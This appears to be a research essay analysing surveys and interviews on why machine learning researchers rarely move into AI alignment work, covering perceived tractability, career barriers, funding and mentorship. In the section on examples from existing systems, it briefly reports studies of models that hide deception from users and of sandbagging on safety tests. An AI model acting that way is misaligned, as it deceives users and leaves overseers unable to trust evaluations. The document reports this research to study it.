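Almost all of the 13 people who were interested said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Researchers need something more concrete than the worry that AI systems might not do what we intend, such as a task on which a system goes wrong, a measure of how badly, and an idea that might improve the result. Interviewees also wanted to know what alignment research included and where it overlapped with their own work.

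David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor who let Gates publish his name, had this difficulty even though he knew the subject well. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), he estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research, and he was far more worried about the future than most interviewees. He had started safety projects that he "gave up on halfway", which he said he was a little ashamed of. He said that he and his collaborators would usually identify a problem and then find that all they could do was "articulate this issue, and then demonstrate it in a toy world".

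One of Duvenaud's examples was a machine that learns what people want by watching what they do. If a distracted driver crashes, the machine might infer that the driver wanted to crash. After he had thought about this for a while, it seemed too obvious to publish. Then somebody else would write the same paper, and it would turn out to be valuable. Duvenaud had a specific question, the skills and plenty of sympathy for the cause, so a newcomer with less conviction would presumably have given up sooner.

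He also thought that some people never got into the field "because it's so obscure right now", which fits with what interviewees said about needing to know more. The neuroscientist complained that machine learning rewards small improvements over competitors' scores and that most conference papers do not examine how the networks work. This complaint was about research in general, and the neuroscientist did not give it as their reason for staying out of alignment.

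Both transcripts are from people who had a lot to say. They illustrate the reasons well, but they can't show how common each reason was among the other interviewees.

### The people Gates did not ask

Across all the interviewees, people who accepted the alignment argument were about twice as likely as those who did not to be interested in alignment research or already doing it. Almost all of this difference comes from whom Gates chose to ask, so it is little evidence that disbelief keeps researchers away.

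Gates tended to skip the question when an interviewee had rejected the arguments or had said that advanced AI would never exist, because asking them to work on a problem they thought imaginary would have annoyed them. The question also came up more often in later interviews than in earlier ones. Readers can calculate the number of people from the percentages the analysts published.

| Argument | Reaction | People | Had a usable answer about working on alignment | Interested or already working on it | Share of all people in the row | Share of those with an answer |
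|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Accepted | 55 | 37 | 12 | 22% | 32% |
| Alignment | Did not accept | 40 | 13 | 4 | 10% | 31% |
| Shutdown | Accepted | 55 | 41 | 14 | 25% | 34% |
| Shutdown | Did not accept | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% | 25% |

(Adding the published percentages for the first row gives 21% instead of 22%, because the analysts had already rounded them.)

The share of a whole group that is interested equals the share with an answer multiplied by the share of those answers that were positive. For the alignment argument this gives:

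accepted: 37/55 × 12/37 = 67% × 32% = 22%

did not accept: 13/40 × 4/13 = 33% × 31% = 10%

The second factor is nearly the same in both lines. The first is twice as large for people who accepted the argument, because Gates was twice as likely to get an answer from them. The denominator includes everyone without an answer, so people who never heard the question count as if they had said no.

The similarity between 32% and 31% does not show that belief makes no difference, because the 31% comes from only 13 people. With 4 of 13 interested, the true share in a large group of similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The 13 were also probably not typical of the 40 who did not accept the argument, since Gates is more likely to have asked the ones who still seemed curious. Gates concedes that interest would probably have matched agreement a little more closely if everyone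 had been asked, because more people would have rejected the arguments and then said they were not interested.

If all 27 sceptics without an answer would have refused, and the 18 accepters without one would have answered like the other accepters, interest would be 10% among sceptics and 32% among accepters. If the missing sceptics would instead have answered like the 13 who did, interest would be almost the same in both groups. The interviews can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. The first seems more likely for people who thought advanced AI would never exist, because three-quarters of them had no usable answer and the few who did all said no.

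A comparison by prior knowledge is similarly limited, because one group had only ten people. Among people with an answer, 37% of those who had heard of AI safety were interested in long-term safety or already working on it, compared with one of the ten who had not heard of it (10%).

Selection weakens the result much less for the researchers who accepted the alignment argument. Gates got usable answers from 37 of the 55, and 25 of those 37 said no, perhaps including some who worked on near-term safety. Even if the other 18 had all been interested, which is very unlikely, 25 of the 55 would still have declined. Persuading researchers that the problem is real may be necessary to get them to work on it, but in these interviews it was often not enough.

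Gates had expected the question about willingness to measure sympathy for the arguments, but decided afterwards that it did not. Interviewees may have taken it as a practical question about whether they were free to take on a project that fitted both their current research and their own idea of alignment, which for some meant ethics. This reading fits the reasons people gave, although Gates admits that it does not fit well with the follow-up months later, when none of the 13 interested people reported doing anything new at work. Gates advised anyone approaching researchers to offer concrete problems close to what they already do, because most people can add a project more easily than they can switch fields.

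## Do researchers think the problem can be worked on now?

Gates's advice to offer researchers concrete problems is only useful if such problems exist. The ESPAI surveys did not ask researchers this directly, but they did ask how valuable it is to work on the alignment problem compared with other problems in AI. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought it was less valuable. By 2023 only 30% thought so, about the same as the share who thought it was more valuable.

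### Three questions about Russell's argument

In the passage that ESPAI respondents read, Stuart Russell describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of them. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Suppose a delivery company tells a planning system to get parcels to customers as fast as possible. The objective gives no weight to the drivers' rest, and every break they skip saves a few minutes, so the fastest plan has no breaks.

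In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% of 1,322 respondents called the problem very important, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Of the 1,274 who judged its difficulty, 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. AI Impacts also asked how valuable it is to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the full answers for 2016, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives those for the next round.

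| Value of working on the problem today | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |

The average answer rose from −0.76 in 2016 to −0.15 in 2022 and +0.02 in 2023, on a scale where −2 means "much less valuable", 0 means "as valuable" and +2 means "much more valuable". This scoring is a crude measure of how far opinion moved, because it treats all the steps between answers as equal.

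The 2016 answers were less favourable than people who cite them tend to suggest. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reported "broad support" among researchers for AI safety arguments, partly because a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable. The share who thought it at least as valuable rose from 36% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

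The share of researchers who called the problem at least very important rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 54% in the last round. Between the last two rounds, the share who put it among the field's most important problems fell from 21% to 13%, while the share who thought it less valuable to work on fell from 40% to 30%. AI Impacts does not say how many people answered these questions in 2022. If it was about 263, as for the priority question, neither of these last two changes is likely to be due to chance. Researchers therefore seem to consider the problem slightly less important than they did in 2022, but work on it slightly more worthwhile.

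### Why an important problem might not be worth working on yet

Some of the gap between importance and value comes from the wording. A researcher who thinks AI has a dozen very important problems can consistently rate this one "very important" and "as valuable as other problems". Only the top answer on importance, "among the most important problems in the field", compares the problem with others. In 2023, 13% chose that answer, whereas 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on than others.

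The published totals also limit what we can say about individuals. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or better, and 69% did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Since these add up to 123%, at least 23% of respondents must have held both opinions. But it is possible that nobody in the 54% was also among the 30% who thought the problem less valuable to work on, because those two groups total less than 100%. In 2016, at least a third of respondents must have thought the problem at least moderately important (70% did) and still less valuable to work on than other problems (63%).

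A simple formula shows how a person can hold both opinions. The value of extra work now is roughly

value = *I* × Δ*p*,

where *I* is how much a solution would matter and Δ*p* is how much the extra work raises the chance of getting one in time. If a problem matters ten times as much as the average problem in AI, but a year of work on it makes only a twentieth as much difference, the work is worth half as much.

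A researcher might think Δ*p* is small for several reasons. It may be too early to work on the problem, because nobody knows how the dangerous systems will be built and a remedy for today's systems may not carry over. The problem may be too vague for a project that a student could finish in a year or two. There may be no measure of progress, so that someone who invents a new training method can't tell whether the resulting system is better aligned or just more polite. Or companies may solve the problem along the way because they need products that follow instructions, in which case one more researcher would make little difference.

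ESPAI respondents were never asked which of these they had in mind, but their other answers give some clues. Few can have thought the problem was easy enough to solve itself, since only 13% called it easier than other problems in 2023. Respondents might still have expected others to solve it, but they were not very hopeful about a related problem. Grace and colleagues asked 912 people whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

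The surveys give mixed support to the idea that it is too early to work on the problem. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task within 45 years. That fell to 37 years in the 2022 survey and 24 years in the 2023 survey. If researchers gave the work low ratings mainly because they thought such machines were far off, their ratings of its value should have risen most between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast moved most. The ratings rose far more between 2016 and 2022. This is weak evidence, because there were only three surveys and the respondents differed each time, but it suggests that something other than shorter forecasts changed researchers' minds. Another result fits the idea better. Russell argues that capable systems will try to acquire resources, but when Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading systems might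 have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Many respondents may therefore have thought the danger was at least twenty years off, or doubted that part of the argument altogether.

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so somebody could check whether the respondents who forecast the latest dates also gave the lowest ratings for value. The answers can't be used to distinguish "too vague" from "no measure of progress", because the survey has no question about either.

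### Interest and the expected date of advanced AI

The 2022 interviews allow a person-by-person comparison. When interviewees gave more than one date for AI that could do every human job, the analysts used the soonest for this comparison, and they classed anyone who was very unsure as "wide range". On that basis, 19 people expected such AI within 50 years, 24 in 50 to 200 years and 9 later than that. Another 20 were classed as "wide range", 21 said it would never happen and 4 gave no usable date.

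Researchers who expected advanced AI later were less interested in alignment research. All three people who already worked on alignment expected advanced AI within 50 years. Those who expected it in more than 200 years were about as uninterested as those who said "never". Of the 13 people who gave a wide range of dates and had a usable answer about alignment, 5 were interested or already involved.

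These groups are very small. Only 51 of the 97 interviewees had a usable answer about alignment, so the group that expected advanced AI after more than 200 years may have included only a handful of those 51. The direction of cause is also uncertain. People may take up alignment because they expect advanced AI soon, or they may come to expect it soon because their colleagues in alignment do.

Still, the pattern is what one would expect if many people thought the work premature, and the neuroscientist gave that reason outright. But advanced AI seeming far off can't be the whole explanation, because 29 of the 45 people who expected it at some point and had a usable answer about alignment still said no.

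### What specialists think they can make progress on

People who already work on safety should know better than most what can be done. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which came largely from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, surveyed 53 specialists. It divided technical work on AI "reliability and security" into 105 areas. The ICML conference abstract, also titled *Expert Survey*, uses the term "safety and security" for the same work.

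The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team chose as examples of each area. About 10% replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who answered questions about themselves, roughly half were academics, and 84% gave machine learning, AI or computer science as their main expertise.

Respondents picked the broad categories they knew and rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with two statements about each area within them. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The team ranked the areas by multiplying their two average scores.

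The ranking left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. It therefore covers robustness but not privacy or fairness, which Gates also counted as near-term safety. The table shows five areas from the top, four that deal with alignment more directly, and the bottom two.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
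|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
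| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

In debate, AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges which is right. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report the information it holds, even if its training rewards an answer people would prefer. Iterated distillation and amplification breaks a hard task into parts that people or weaker systems can check, and uses the results to train a stronger system. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI system, instead of a person, rates the answers of the model being trained. The bottom two areas belong to the general theory of how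 neural networks learn.

The exact order means little where only three or four people rated an area. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth. The result for hidden capabilities is much more reliable, because sixteen people rated that area and hardly disagreed.

O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 specialists rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the average respondent rated about ten areas. Someone with a one-in-three chance of rating any given area that highly on both would do so at least once in ten areas 98% of the time. Many respondents were also judging areas in which they had published, and because the survey was anonymous, the team could not check whether they favoured those areas.

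### More tractable, or just narrower?

Safety specialists give alignment methods only middling tractability scores. If they simply found alignment easier to work on than outsiders do, those scores should be high. The survey grouped debate, amplification, AI feedback and two similar methods under "scalable oversight and alignment techniques". Averaged over all the ratings, these five areas score 3.3 for tractability, closer to "neutral" than to "agree". Four areas about how to evaluate AI systems, each rated by 15 or 16 people, average 4.1.

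The specialists' optimism was therefore mostly about finding out what a system can do and catching it when it misbehaves. Russell's passage is about the broader and harder task of giving a system the right goals. On that task, the specialists sound rather like the conference authors in ESPAI, who thought the problem was important and difficult but did not think working on it was an especially good use of the next year.

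However, the tractability question favoured evaluation because it was about measurable progress within two years, which is easier to promise in a field devoted to measurement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that eliciting latent knowledge probably needs a longer and larger programme, and a field can be worth starting now even if it takes ten years. Different people also chose to rate different categories, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the raters.

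The comparison also includes no outsiders, because nobody gave the list of 105 areas to ordinary conference authors. They might have scored the alignment methods at 2, where the specialists gave 3.3. In that case, the specialists did see more to do on alignment methods than outsiders, though less than they saw in evaluation. The survey does show that the specialists could name dozens of specific things to work on, which is what the interested people in Gates's interviews said they lacked.

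Specialists disagreed about some of these, most widely about building verifiably safe AI systems. Twelve people rated the tractability of that work, and their ratings had a variance of 2.97, compared with a little over 4 for an even split between 1s and 5s. One respondent pointed out that even evaluation has a difficult part. Detecting a dangerous ability that researchers already suspect may be feasible, but finding one that nobody has thought of is much harder.

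### Examples from existing systems

Some of the people who turned Gates down in 2022 wanted to see examples of alignment problems in existing systems first. Such examples would answer the complaints that the problem is vague and that nobody can measure progress. They would also help answer the complaint that it is too early to work on the problem, at least for faults likely to persist in later systems.

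Researchers now have many more examples of models misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 work by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn on models that hide deceptive behaviour from their users. They also cite research on "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it could, so that it looks less dangerous than it is. Developers and outside evaluators continued to document cases of misbehaviour in 2025 and 2026.

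Researchers also deliberately train simplified models to have particular faults, so that they can study how each fault arises and what removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In the 2025 survey, fourteen specialists gave this area average ratings of 4.07 for importance and 3.86 for tractability. That placed it among the more promising work in the field, though in 2022 David Duvenaud had seemed disappointed that he could produce only toy demonstrations of much the same kind.

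Whether such cases would satisfy the interviewees depends on what they doubted. A model organism gives an experimenter something to measure, but someone built in its fault deliberately, so it won't persuade a person who thinks designers would never do that. Unintended faults in a commercial system are better evidence against that objection.

In later studies, nobody seems to have asked comparable researchers whether the new examples had changed their willingness to work on alignment. The 2023 ESPAI took place before most of the examples appeared and had no question about willingness, and most of the 53 specialists were already in the field. The most informative people to ask would be the interviewees who said in 2022 that they wanted examples. Of the 86 people Gates wrote to that July, 82 replied, so a second follow-up might well get answers.

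## How much do careers and funding keep people away?

People who already want to work on AI safety complain mostly about a shortage of jobs and experienced supervisors. Fewer mention grants. It is much less clear how many machine learning researchers stay out for these reasons, because most have probably never looked for a way in.

Three obstacles to working on AI safety are easy to confuse. Some people don't want to enter the field. Others want to but can't find a paid position. Academics who are already able to do safety work may hold back because it would mean publishing fewer papers and perhaps missing out on their next job. A new fellowship would help a programmer looking for a paid position, but it wouldn't do much for a doctoral student who still needs conference papers.

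### What would-be entrants asked for in 2021

AI Safety Support's early 2021 survey of career bottlenecks reached people who were already interested in AI safety, perhaps half of them through Rob Miles's videos. Many of those viewers may have had no training in machine learning.

According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics in the survey were less concerned with funding than people in industry were, which surprised the analyst. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects. People in industry more often wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and some way to signal their skills.

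One possible explanation is that doctoral students already have an income and a place to work, so a good problem may be enough to get them started, while a software engineer who wants to do research full time has to replace a salary first. Nobody tested this explanation, and the groups were small. The question about what would help had 89 answers from industry and 31 from academia, so a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The question about missing information had 38 and 27 answers, which raises that threshold to about 25 points.

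The survey also invited people to write a wish list, and AI Safety Support published its replies. One person wanted decent pay, job security and visible results. AI Safety Support replied that "as a rule, junior researchers don't get job security." It suggested that anyone who wanted financial security should take a well-paid job in another field and later use the savings to pay themselves or another safety researcher. A second person wanted not to need a day job, and got a list of grant funds and the address of a project in Blackpool that offered free housing and food. A third asked for posts with lower educational requirements that could serve as a stepping stone, and was told that a PhD is exactly that.

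The same respondents said that having your own research ideas mattered most for getting a research job. Even internships often required applicants to write a research proposal. This is hard for newcomers, since people usually learn to pick good problems by working with someone who already can.

AI Safety Support listed only the wishes to which it had a useful reply, so the list doesn't show how common each wish was. One of the organisers later recalled that many respondents had wanted help that already existed but didn't know about it. The organiser guessed that these were 20% to 70% of respondents. That range is too wide to be much use, but even the low end would mean that one respondent in five could have found at least some of the help they lacked.

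The results were similar among people around the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The vast majority of the 61 respondents planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship next. Many also mentioned further reading, or starting or finishing a degree. Only two said they would seek funding, but the other 59 may also have needed money. A job comes with a salary, whereas "seeking funding" suggests applying for a grant to work alone, and few people would feel ready for that after an introductory course. The question was also about plans, so the answers provide little evidence about what had stopped anyone so far.

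### Scoring the barriers

An organiser who supports people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand asked about obstacles more directly in 2024. The organiser interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and grouped the problems they described into 15 barriers. Then 37 people, 17 who already worked in AI safety and 20 who hoped to, scored how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The table shows eight of the barriers. The first column of scores includes three people who worked, or wanted to work, on building up the field.

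| Barrier | Everyone (37) | Technical work (21) | Governance and policy (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few local, well-paid jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Unsure how much they need to learn | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Difficulty finding a way through the funding system | 2.47 | 2.30 | 2.69 |
| Unclear where their skills would be useful | 2.36 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
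| Their own finances | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.92 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Difficulty getting career advice | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.77 |

A score of 3 means "moderately", so even the top two barriers were not overwhelming for the average respondent. If the answers varied about as much as answers on such scales usually do, each score in the first column has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, which is too wide to conclude that jobs mattered more than mentorship. A difference between the technical and governance groups needs to be about one point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the difference for feedback is clearly bigger than that.

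The technical group, which is the closest to machine learning researchers, ranked mentorship at the top and their own finances near the bottom. A grant would cover their living costs, but it wouldn't give them a mentor who could point out flaws in the design of their experiments.

Australia and New Zealand have few local safety organisations, so people in London or Berkeley might score jobs quite differently. Moving abroad gets around this shortage but creates other problems. Two-thirds of the respondents already felt lonely or disconnected "sometimes" or "often" while pursuing these careers in their own region.

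All 15 barriers came from interviews with people who were working in AI safety or trying to enter the field. The list did not include finding other research more interesting or not believing the arguments. Someone who had given up on working in AI safety for either reason would have had nowhere to record it, and probably would not have taken the survey.

The barriers people notice can also change as they get further into the field. Condor Camp, a training programme, brought 24 people together in South Africa in November 2024. Of the respondents to its opening survey, 60% named a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering AI safety, and fewer did so at the end. Eight participants then applied for entry-level positions. All eight passed the initial screening, but only two reached the later stages. For the other six, competition had presumably become a more pressing problem than knowledge.

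People from Condor and two other projects also asked newcomers "what's stopping you?" in a short questionnaire (carolinaollive, 2024, *Aspiring Jr. AI safety researchers*). The answers would have been a useful check on the Australian and New Zealand results, but the organisers do not seem to have published them.

### More applicants than supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations ranging from AI companies to think tanks and government bodies. The interviewees described many talented junior people entering a field that lacked the capacity to absorb them. For technical organisations, a major reason was the shortage of senior researchers who could supervise.

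Extra money removes this limit only slowly. Suppose an organisation has three senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors properly. Even if a donor offers to pay for thirty juniors, the organisation can use only twelve until it finds more senior people. If it hires all thirty anyway, everyone gets worse supervision.

Organisations in this position look for people who need very little supervision, which usually means people who have done similar work before. They also can't risk many hiring mistakes, so they rely on having worked with the candidate or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A good machine learning student whose referees are unknown in AI safety therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if the student's papers have done well.

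Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to check a stranger from scratch. Hiring acquaintances saves a small team a lot of time, but it makes getting a first job depend heavily on whom the applicant has met.

MATS Research also heard about limits other than supervision. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had already filled their allotted positions. AI companies also tended to hire from among their own engineers, who already knew the company's systems, for jobs building safety measures into products. Outsiders can't easily learn that work because only those companies do it.

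AI was making junior jobs harder to get. Employers found that experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and produced software that had to be rewritten later. At the end of 2025, the organisations predicted that they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Coding agents have improved so much since then that two years now looks more likely than five.

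MATS Research based these findings on impressions from interviews rather than counts, and it chose the organisations itself. It also runs a fellowship programme and was asking for donations, so it has an interest in concluding that such programmes play a crucial part in hiring. The shortage of supervisors is easier to believe because people who wanted supervision complained about it too. Technical respondents in Australia and New Zealand, who had no programme to promote, had put mentorship first.

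Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to the MATS programme had grown about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Some of that growth will come from people who apply to every programme they can find, and rejected applicants may still go on to work on safety. But an increase this large shows that more than a handful of people want to do this work.

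Getting into a training programme doesn't guarantee a job in AI safety either. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a 2024 post, many people who had just finished MATS or a similar programme had no firm plan for what to do next. Some worked independently, and others applied for jobs in what the post called a very competitive market. Finding work doesn't seem to have become much easier since then. In December 2026, Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, described several months of applying for research assistant work in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". One applicant's experience proves little by itself, but it fits the employers' account.

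Employers now offer senior people high pay to work on safety. In November 2026 Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers to apply for research placements of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required. The pay was equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Pay is unlikely to stop people like these from trying safety research. They might still worry about what happens after the placement, or about moving, since most of Anthropic's full-time research jobs require people to live near San Francisco.

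Money still limits other parts of the field. Arkose, a small non-profit that advised experienced machine learning professionals on moving into safety research, ran out of money and closed in 2025, even though the field was short of senior people. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, but they turned it down with little feedback, and it could only guess why.

### What safety work might cost an academic

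Doctoral students who already have a stipend and a supervisor can work on safety without being hired by a safety organisation, but they still need to produce papers and have someone approve their topic. No published survey seems to have asked machine learning doctoral students how they chose their subject and whether they had considered safety. The closest evidence comes from students in general, researchers in neighbouring fields and people already working on safety.

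Nature Portfolio (2025) asked 3,785 doctoral students across all subjects what concerned them most about their experience. Financial pressures came up in 42% of answers and pressure to publish in 41%. But a student can worry about publishing and still have chosen their topic purely out of curiosity.

The signs that careers and funding affect researchers' choice of topic are clearer in AI for social impact, a field in which researchers build AI systems for public benefit, often with partner organisations. Researchers interviewed for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) said that academic computer science rewards publishing many papers, which fieldwork rarely produces. Many projects need a lot of engineering before anyone can use the result, and reviewers seldom regard that work as new research. Early in their career, one interviewee disguised fieldwork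 as the "applications" section of a more conventional paper to improve its chances of acceptance.

Some safety research has the same problem. A researcher who spends a year finding out why a model misbehaves in one hospital may help that hospital but produce nothing a reviewer would call novel. Other safety research fits the conference format easily, because it introduces a method and compares it with earlier ones on a standard test. The harm to a student's publication record therefore probably varies a lot by topic.

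For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They asked what gets in the way of research with human participants, such as an experiment on whether people grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. The effect on publications averaged only 1.0, and the effect on careers 0.93.

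In research, concerns about time and money are hard to separate from concerns about one's academic record, so this result may overstate how much more people worry about time and money. One interviewee described a colleague who was running large studies with human participants and wanted to go back to building a benchmark, which takes a few months and "then it's done". That colleague would probably have ticked "time" on the questionnaire, but part of the problem with a long study is that it delays the next paper.

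Averages can also hide people for whom a barrier is decisive. An average of 0.93 could mean that nearly everybody feels a slight effect on their career, or that 23% of people feel the strongest possible effect and everyone else feels none. In their interviews, Bo and colleagues found that career and publication pressures mattered acutely to some people, and that such limits affected junior researchers most. One student, whose supervisor cared about benchmark scores and building human-level AI, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research.

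The cost of a study also influences which questions researchers choose. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a major grant and had to abandon a planned study of how people interact with AI, which was expected to cost $300,000. Even researchers who are fully committed to safety may therefore choose the safety questions they can afford to study.

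All of this evidence comes from people who got into the field and stayed. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a safety and ethics conference, among attendees who had at least one published paper or a senior position. Their sample would miss anyone who had looked at the career risks and gone back to ordinary machine learning, so 0.93 probably understates how much career worries matter to people considering such work. The score also covers only one kind of method within safety and ethics. Nobody has published a comparable score for the drawbacks of taking up safety research in the first place.

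Working on some safety topics may now even help a researcher's career instead of harming it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a personal account of academic life, says that many academics first ask whether a project would make a publishable and popular paper. If so, a topic becomes less harmful to a career as it becomes fashionable. Naomi Saphra of Harvard, who studies how language models work internally, told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Some professors in her field had started to take on such work because students wanted supervisors for it.

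*Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 58% of the software engineering researchers surveyed felt under pressure to link their work to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers, in order to stay relevant, advance or secure funding. One wrote that any funding proposal now had to mention generative AI. Many academics will evidently adjust their topic to get funding, and there is no obvious reason why machine learning researchers should be different.

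At present, though, most of the money for alignment research comes from a few private donors. Transformer reported that US federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, though not all of this went to technical research or to universities. A professor who normally pays students from federal grants would have to learn to work with a different kind of funder before hiring anyone to work on alignment. This may be a bigger obstacle than AI Safety Support's survey suggests, because "academics" in that survey could include students who had never had to raise a grant.

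### People who never looked for a way in

Surveys of people who have seriously considered AI safety work can make a shortage of jobs look like the main reason researchers don't do it, because they leave out everyone who hasn't considered it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 machine learning researchers have seriously considered safety work, and that 20 of them now do it, 60 can't find a place and 20 gave up for other reasons. A survey of the 100 would find that a lack of places kept out 60% of them, but those 60 people are only 6% of all 1,000 researchers.

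The shortage could still matter a great deal. In the invented example, the number of people doing safety research would rise from 20 to 80 if the 60 found places. A lack of jobs could also be the quickest problem to fix, even if it explains very little about why researchers across the field don't work on safety.

The 2022 interviews are better evidence about the 900, because Gates's invitations did not mention safety. Many of those who declined alignment work said the problem was not theirs to solve, and the need for incentives came up mainly among the 13 who were interested. People generally start to worry about pay and supervisors once they have some interest in doing the work.

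Arkose's outreach gives a more recent hint of how many experienced researchers have that wish. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose emailed 200 to 500 machine learning professionals a week to offer them a call about safety research, choosing those it thought most likely to benefit, and 2.3% responded. The emails led to 179 calls with authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If Arkose kept up that pace throughout, it sent about 16,000 to 40,000 emails, which works out to roughly one call with such an author for every 90 to 220 emails.

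Arkose's response rate is low next to the 15% who answered the 2023 ESPAI, but the comparison is unfair. AI Impacts paid people to fill in a questionnaire, while Arkose was proposing a conversation about changing what they work on. Busy researchers also delete unsolicited emails whatever the subject, and some of those who ignored Arkose may already have been working on safety. The low response is consistent with few experienced researchers looking for a way into safety work, but it doesn't prove that the rest would refuse.

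Career obstacles may also matter to people who have never considered safety. People with no interest in the subject have no reason to find out what it pays or whether their department would accept a thesis on it. If they became interested, they might face the same obstacles that newcomers describe.

The lack of interest among experienced researchers also worsens the shortage of junior places, because juniors need supervisors. If one supervisor can take four juniors, each senior researcher who moves into safety work opens up four junior places, as long as someone funds them.

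## Does safety research look credible to other researchers?

One possible reason why experienced researchers take little interest in safety work is that they think it is unsound. No large survey has asked them to judge its quality. AI Impacts came closest in the ESPAI, when it asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from "misunderstandings of AI research". Grace and colleagues report these answers:

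| Concerns come from misunderstandings | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

The top two answers add up to 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, when 671 people answered. The difference could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear whose concerns the question refers to. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public, and Gates's interviews fit that reading. Ten interviewees talked about how the public sees AI, and the analysts tagged all ten as saying that people were misinformed, frightened or in need of education. Of the 28 who discussed policy, 11 said that policymakers didn't know enough. An ESPAI respondent who was thinking of the public could blame misunderstanding "to a large extent" and still respect a colleague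 who tests models for deception.

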